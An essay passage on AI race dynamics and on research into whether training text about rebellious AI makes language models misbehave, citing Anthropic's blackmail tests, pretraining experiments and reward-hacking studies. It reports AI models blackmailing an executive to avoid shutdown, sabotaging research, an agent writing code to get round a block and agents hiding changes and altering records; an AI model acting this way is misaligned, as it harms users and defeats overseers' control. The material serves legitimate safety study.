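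Those models were more like WOPR, the computer in *WarGames* that cannot tell a game from a war, than like Agent-4, which deliberately conceals what it is doing. The incidents are evidence that capable models can do serious things their makers did not intend, but not that the models had a secret plan. They also weaken any assumption that companies will keep such systems safely inside a test environment. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead likewise doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic have reached the level of security that the story gave OpenBrain by mid-2026.

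Many people in the industry want the ability to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed letting the government block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

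A 90-day wait would have given the researchers in *AI 2027* enough time to examine Agent-4, but it would have lasted about as long as OpenBrain's lead. A country with a four-month lead could wait once and stay ahead even if its rival did not wait, but two waits would take six months. It would lose less of its lead if its companies could do other useful research in the meantime, and none if both countries waited. The proposal therefore does not require an agreement with China at first, but it may come to depend on one if models improve quickly.

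### Does talk of a race create one?

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that describing AI development as a race was itself dangerous. People who believe they are in a race have a reason to neglect safety, avoid public debate and see a foreign laboratory as an enemy. Rivals who see them behave this way conclude that they are in a race too. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended talking about AI as a shared project instead, though they acknowledged that companies and countries were already competing.

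Expecting an event can make it happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the standard example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. The same can happen in the earlier game about handing over command. When the danger is moderate, a government should hand over command if it becomes sure enough that its rival will.

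In the real Cold War, a mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles shaped an American election and budget. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown American officials that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, far fewer than the United States. The United States still went on to build about a thousand Minuteman missiles, though the mistaken belief was not the only reason, and the Soviet Union did later build a huge arsenal of its own.

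Kokotajlo and colleagues say emphatically that they are not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hope their story does not come true. This answers a charge about their motives, but customers in a bank run do not want the bank to fail either. The story's effect depends on how powerful readers respond. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. In an interview with *The New York Times* in May 2025, he said he worried about a pause because China might not pause as well. The same argument wins the committee's vote in the race ending. Vance could easily have held this view before he read the story, so it is weak evidence that the story encouraged racing. It does suggest that a warning about a race may not persuade a reader to leave it.

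The same group has since put more effort into describing a way out of the race. In July 2026 it published a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open, and spreading power among more companies and countries. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September, according to AI Futures Project. If race stories can encourage races, detailed stories about agreements might make them easier to imagine, but there is little evidence yet for either effect.

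The main reply to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh is that the rivalry is real and that changing the vocabulary will not end it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. He notes that the White House has called for American dominance in AI. In May 2026, President Trump postponed an order on voluntary reviews of new models because he wanted nothing to interfere with America's lead over China. He signed a weaker version in June.

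These facts show that governments act on the rivalry, but they also support part of the argument they were cited against. Trump gave China as a reason for postponing even a voluntary safety measure, and a political group funded by AI investors warns that regulation would let China get ahead. Real rivals can still exaggerate how close their contest is or what the winner will gain. The missing "China Wakes Up" is a reason to check those claims, since a government may be racing against an effort its rival has not yet made.

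Ferguson draws a different lesson from the Cold War. He compares the present with the late 1950s and early 1960s and argues for a quick move to détente based on AI arms control, rather than waiting for a crisis like the one over Cuba. The comparison is limited because satellites can count missile silos and find large data centres, but they cannot show how capable a model is or what it is for. An agreement would probably have to begin with what inspectors can check, such as chips and electricity use.

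### Scenarios with no seizure of power

Other writers think that both the Cold War plots and *AI 2027* focus too much on a decisive moment. Jedlička discusses two of their scenarios, both from 2025. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe "gradual disempowerment", in which AI systems replace people at work, produce more of the culture and run more of the government. Institutions come to need people less as workers, taxpayers and voters, and slowly stop serving them. Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, attacks on computer systems and economic disruption, that accumulate and weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse.

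These scenarios are closer to Butler and Forster than to Jones. Butler compared humanity's future with the lives of horses and dogs, and Ferguson cites the historian Matthew Lowenstein on what later happened to the horses. The number on American farms fell from about 20 million in the 1910s to 1.6 million in 1974, after engines took over their work. The decline happened without any hostile plan, because people stopped breeding animals they no longer needed.

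The two kinds of scenario overlap. In the race ending, people lose control more than two years before Consensus-1 kills them. During those years they approve one useful request after another, enjoy new medicines and keep their official titles. If the story ended in 2029, it would be an unusually fast case of gradual disempowerment. Its Cold War elements explain why nobody stops, and the bargain between the machines explains why neither country can use its own system against the other's.

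Jedlička objects that societies in the gradual scenarios drift towards disaster almost without a struggle. He argues that people, unlike horses, interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, and that the mere expectation of powerful AI could cause a major social conflict before the machines themselves do. *AI 2027* includes protests, congressional subpoenas and an angry public, but they change very little, which may be one of its less realistic features. Ferguson reports that in 2025 local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 American data centre projects, worth a combined $156 billion.

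## Can stories of rebellious machines make AI models misbehave?

Some researchers suspect that expecting AI to rebel could make it rebel, much as expecting a bank to fail can make it fail. Language models learn from huge collections of text, which include novels, film plots and forum arguments about Skynet. If a model learns from this text that AI systems deceive people and resist being switched off, it may do the same when its developers tell it that it is an AI.

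### From stories to behaviour

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from much of the internet. Good predictions depend on who is speaking, since a doctor and a con man would finish the same sentence differently. The resulting model, called a base model, can continue a text in the manner of almost any character.

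In post-training, developers use examples and rewards to make the model behave like one character, a helpful assistant, but the training cannot cover every situation. In an unfamiliar one, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining about AI characters, many of whom are villains. It could then rebel without wanting to, because rebellion is a likely next event in a story about an AI.

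Online essayists had discussed versions of this idea since at least 2022. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, named it "self-fulfilling misalignment" in an essay he posted as TurnTrout (2025), *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. In the comments under the essay, he said he wanted researchers to scatter "doom text" through pretraining data and check whether the effect remained strong. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* later quoted him as saying the effect was still "pretty hypothetical".

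In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that stories of AI rebellion could shape models' expectations about their own behaviour and so cause them to rebel. He also described other ways training might go wrong, such as a model taking moral ideas to extremes or concluding that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else.

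### Training models on good and bad AI

*We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, from the AI Futures Project, describes an early test that Hu and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained one version of Claude on invented documents saying that Claude constantly cheats on its tasks, and another on invented documents saying that it never does. The first version cheated more, but further training on behaviour removed most of the difference.

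Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the kind of experiment Turner had asked for. They compared models with 6.9 billion weights, small by current standards, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in what their training text said about AI. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed documents that discussed AI or described intelligent machines as evil, which made up about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. Others learned from ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of invented documents in which AI systems behaved either badly or well when the stakes were high.

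The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with a good and a bad option. In one, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor. It can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios. In those, the models chose the bad option this often:

| Text about AI in the training data | Before post-training | After post-training |
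|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad AI added only near the end | 67–74% | 42–43% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good AI added only near the end | 1–6% | 9–14% |

The figures after post-training come from models with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

Text about good AI had the clearest effect. It cut bad choices from 40 to 6 per cent even in the 1,503 scenarios that the invented documents did not cover, so the model had not just memorised the answers.

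The results for text about bad AI are harder to interpret. When the researchers spread it throughout training, the model made only slightly more bad choices, and after post-training it behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may remove bad behaviour more easily if the model already has a clear representation of it. The same kind of text did much more harm when it was added near the end of pretraining, and much of that harm remained after post-training.

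Guessing would produce 50 per cent bad choices, so the model with ordinary web text did little better than chance. It also had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position in the list, which pushes its score towards 50 per cent because the researchers averaged over both orders. The fall from 45 to 31 per cent is therefore weaker evidence against ordinary web text than it seems. But guessing cannot explain rates of around 70 per cent, so text about bad AI can make a small model choose worse.

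The experiment does not show that fiction in particular caused the misbehavior. The filter removed news and technical papers along with science fiction, and the invented documents included research papers, textbook chapters and film plots. Tice and colleagues did test fiction separately, but only with stories about good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories helped much less than documents that directly described how an AI should act in a crisis. Much of their text was plot and scenery, and they were less similar to the test. Stories about bad AI may have a weak effect for the same reasons, at least in small models.

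### Anthropic's blackmail tests

Anthropic had to explain a more dramatic failure in one of its 2025 tests, in which a model working as an email agent found that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96 per cent of runs, and models from other companies sometimes did the same.

In May 2026 Anthropic posted on X that the original source of Claude's blackmail attempts was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in their technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, and considered three explanations: Claude's safety training might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, training for other abilities might have caused it as a side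 effect, or the safety training might have left a gap that habits from pretraining filled.

They think this was largely due to the gap between Claude's safety training, almost all of which consisted of ordinary chats, and the test, in which it acted on its own with software tools. They suggest that Claude treated the scenario as the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in such a story would. They say Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AI characters from science fiction.

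One piece of evidence comes from a related test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. The safety training seems to have been tied partly to the character of Claude, and to have been less effective when the model played another character. Even when the AI was called Claude, though, the model misbehaved fairly often.

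Kutasov and colleagues also had a model write stories about AI characters who follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. Many of the stories were about difficult conversations, and none was specifically about blackmail. A large set of these stories, together with documents about the constitution, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

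These experiments show that stories about well-behaved AI help, but they don't show that the old science fiction caused the blackmail, because none of them removed it from Claude's training. The improvement also didn't require fiction. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, its average rate of misbehaviour in three tests fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. This took a small fraction of the text that training on imitations of the tests had needed.

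The documents a model is trained on can also influence what it learns later. In another Anthropic experiment, two models first learned from different statements of values, then received identical training on preferences about cheese. Each model extended its preferences to subjects such as art and transport in line with its own statement. If science fiction works in the same way, it could affect how a model generalises from its safety training, as well as how it behaves in situations that training doesn't cover.

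### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Developers also reward models for finishing difficult tasks, which could teach a model to treat people as obstacles. AI Futures Project thinks post-training influences a model's values much more than pretraining does. It points out that Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like the Terminator. It also describes an AI agent at the software company Replit that kept trying to edit a file despite instructions not to. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate program to get round the block, then tried to talk users into making the change. An agent trained above all to complete its task might well behave this way, and the behavior doesn't resemble the plot of a robot rebellion story.

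Kutasov and colleagues reply that their models' behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, the stage that uses rewards. But they tested this on exercises meant to make the model harmless, which provides little evidence about what happens when the rewards are for writing code or winning games. They acknowledge that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, reports that the company has since deliberately built a reward-seeking model to see how badly it would behave. The model behaved very badly, which shows that a drive for reward can be dangerous, but not that such a drive caused the blackmail.

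Rewards and stories may also combine to cause misbehaviour. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic told Claude not to cheat, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and it also began to misbehave in other ways. Amodei thinks it had concluded that it was a "bad person". When Anthropic instead told Claude that cheating was welcome, the wider misbehaviour stopped. Claude cheated because cheating could earn rewards, but the misbehaviour may have spread because of something Claude had learned about bad characters.

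Other critics blame the tests. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter argues that tales of scheming AI reveal more about people than about language models. She begins with the historian Yuval Noah Harari's story of how GPT-4 tricked a human worker into solving a visual puzzle for it. Harari leaves out that researchers had guided the model. Gefter compares such tests to improvised theatre. On this view, Claude was continuing a thriller that Anthropic had started.

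That is close to what Kutasov and colleagues think happened. The main disagreement is about whether the behaviour would occur outside a test. Amodei reports that when researchers altered a model internally to make it believe nobody was testing it, it behaved worse. If it had been misbehaving only because it was being tested, it should have behaved better. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell tells Gefter that role-play can also do real damage if the system has access to someone's bank account. The Claude models that broke into outside companies' systems in 2026 had been told they were in a simulation.

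A model might also resist shutdown for the same reason HAL did, which is that it cannot achieve its goal once it is off. In one version of the blackmail test, Claude's instructions were to serve American interests, and it reasoned that being decommissioned "would end my ability to do so". Claude could have worked this out for itself or been imitating HAL, and the transcript fits both explanations equally well.

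The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, whom Gefter also interviewed, rejects the idea that survival could matter to a machine merely as a means to something else. In his view, a system cares about surviving only if it has something like a living body, which falls apart unless it keeps maintaining itself. Nothing a chatbot writes affects its own existence in this way. This is a serious argument that today's models do not care whether they survive, but a model could block its own shutdown without caring. A chess program similarly protects its queen without caring about it, because losing the queen makes a win less likely.

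### Experiments that could separate them

Each explanation predicts that a different change would reduce the blackmail:

| Suspected cause | What researchers could change | Result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Stories about AI | Remove rebellious machines from pretraining and keep everything else, including technical writing | Less blackmail after identical post-training |
| Rewards for finishing tasks | Test the same model before and after it trains on rewarded tasks | Blackmail appears or increases during that training |
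| A goal that requires survival | Tell the model that its replacement will pursue the same goal equally well | Blackmail mostly stops |
| The design of the test | Hide the affair and the shutdown among thousands of dull emails | Less blackmail, because the scenario no longer resembles a thriller |

Tice and colleagues came closest to running the first of these experiments, but their models were too weak to work as agents. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and repeating the experiment with one that could manage an office's email would cost far more.

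In a cheaper experiment, researchers could write thousands of stories in which AI systems recite the alphabet before a shutdown, a habit that serves no purpose, and add the stories to a model's pretraining data. If the finished model did the same, neither rewards nor the usefulness of survival could explain it. That result would show that fiction can shape what models do, but not how much of the blackmail it caused.

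### Removing the stories or adding better ones

If the stories do cause harm, one remedy is to filter them out of the training data. Filtering helped in the experiment by Tice and colleagues, but adding good examples helped much more. Doing both reduced bad choices to 7 per cent after post-training, compared with 9 per cent for good examples alone.

Filtering may also leave a model ignorant of how an AI should behave. The filtered model had seen almost nothing about AI systems in dangerous situations. On a personality test, it scored worse for traits such as psychopathy than the model trained on ordinary text, probably because it knew too little about how an AI should behave and was closer to guessing. The documents about good AI, by contrast, often describe a system that considers a harmful action and rejects it. A model can learn from them what the danger looks like and how to respond.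 It would also be more useful to people who study AI takeover than a model that knew nothing about the subject.

Filtering out stories about evil machines would still leave stories about people, such as Macbeth. Models learn about ambition and betrayal from these and can apply what they learn to themselves. Harmless-looking text can also cause problems. The researcher Owain Evans told Zershaaneh Qureshi of the 80,000 Hours Podcast about a model trained on innocuous facts, such as a person's favourite composer. The facts were true of Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. A filter that checks documents one at a time would miss this. Tice and colleagues see a better case for removing specific technical information that could help a model avoid detection, such as how developers monitor its reasoning.

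AI Futures Project has an interest in the question because its own scenario describes an AI takeover in detail. It argues that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", and that if such text proves harmful, companies should clean their data instead of asking writers to keep quiet. It adds that if bad stories can make AI worse, a million good ones should make it better. Ed Finn of Arizona State University also wants to improve the stories that models learn from, as he explains in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (2026).

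Examples of good AI behaviour do not prevent all misbehaviour. Models trained on a narrow set of harmful answers sometimes start to misbehave much more widely, and Tice and colleagues found that earlier training on text about good AI did not prevent this. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the original test. This is weak evidence about Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic had trained it on close imitations of the test, which it did not do with later models. But a follow-up study on Anthropic's research blog found AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, which is more like ordinary office misconduct than the behaviour of a fictional AI such as Skynet.
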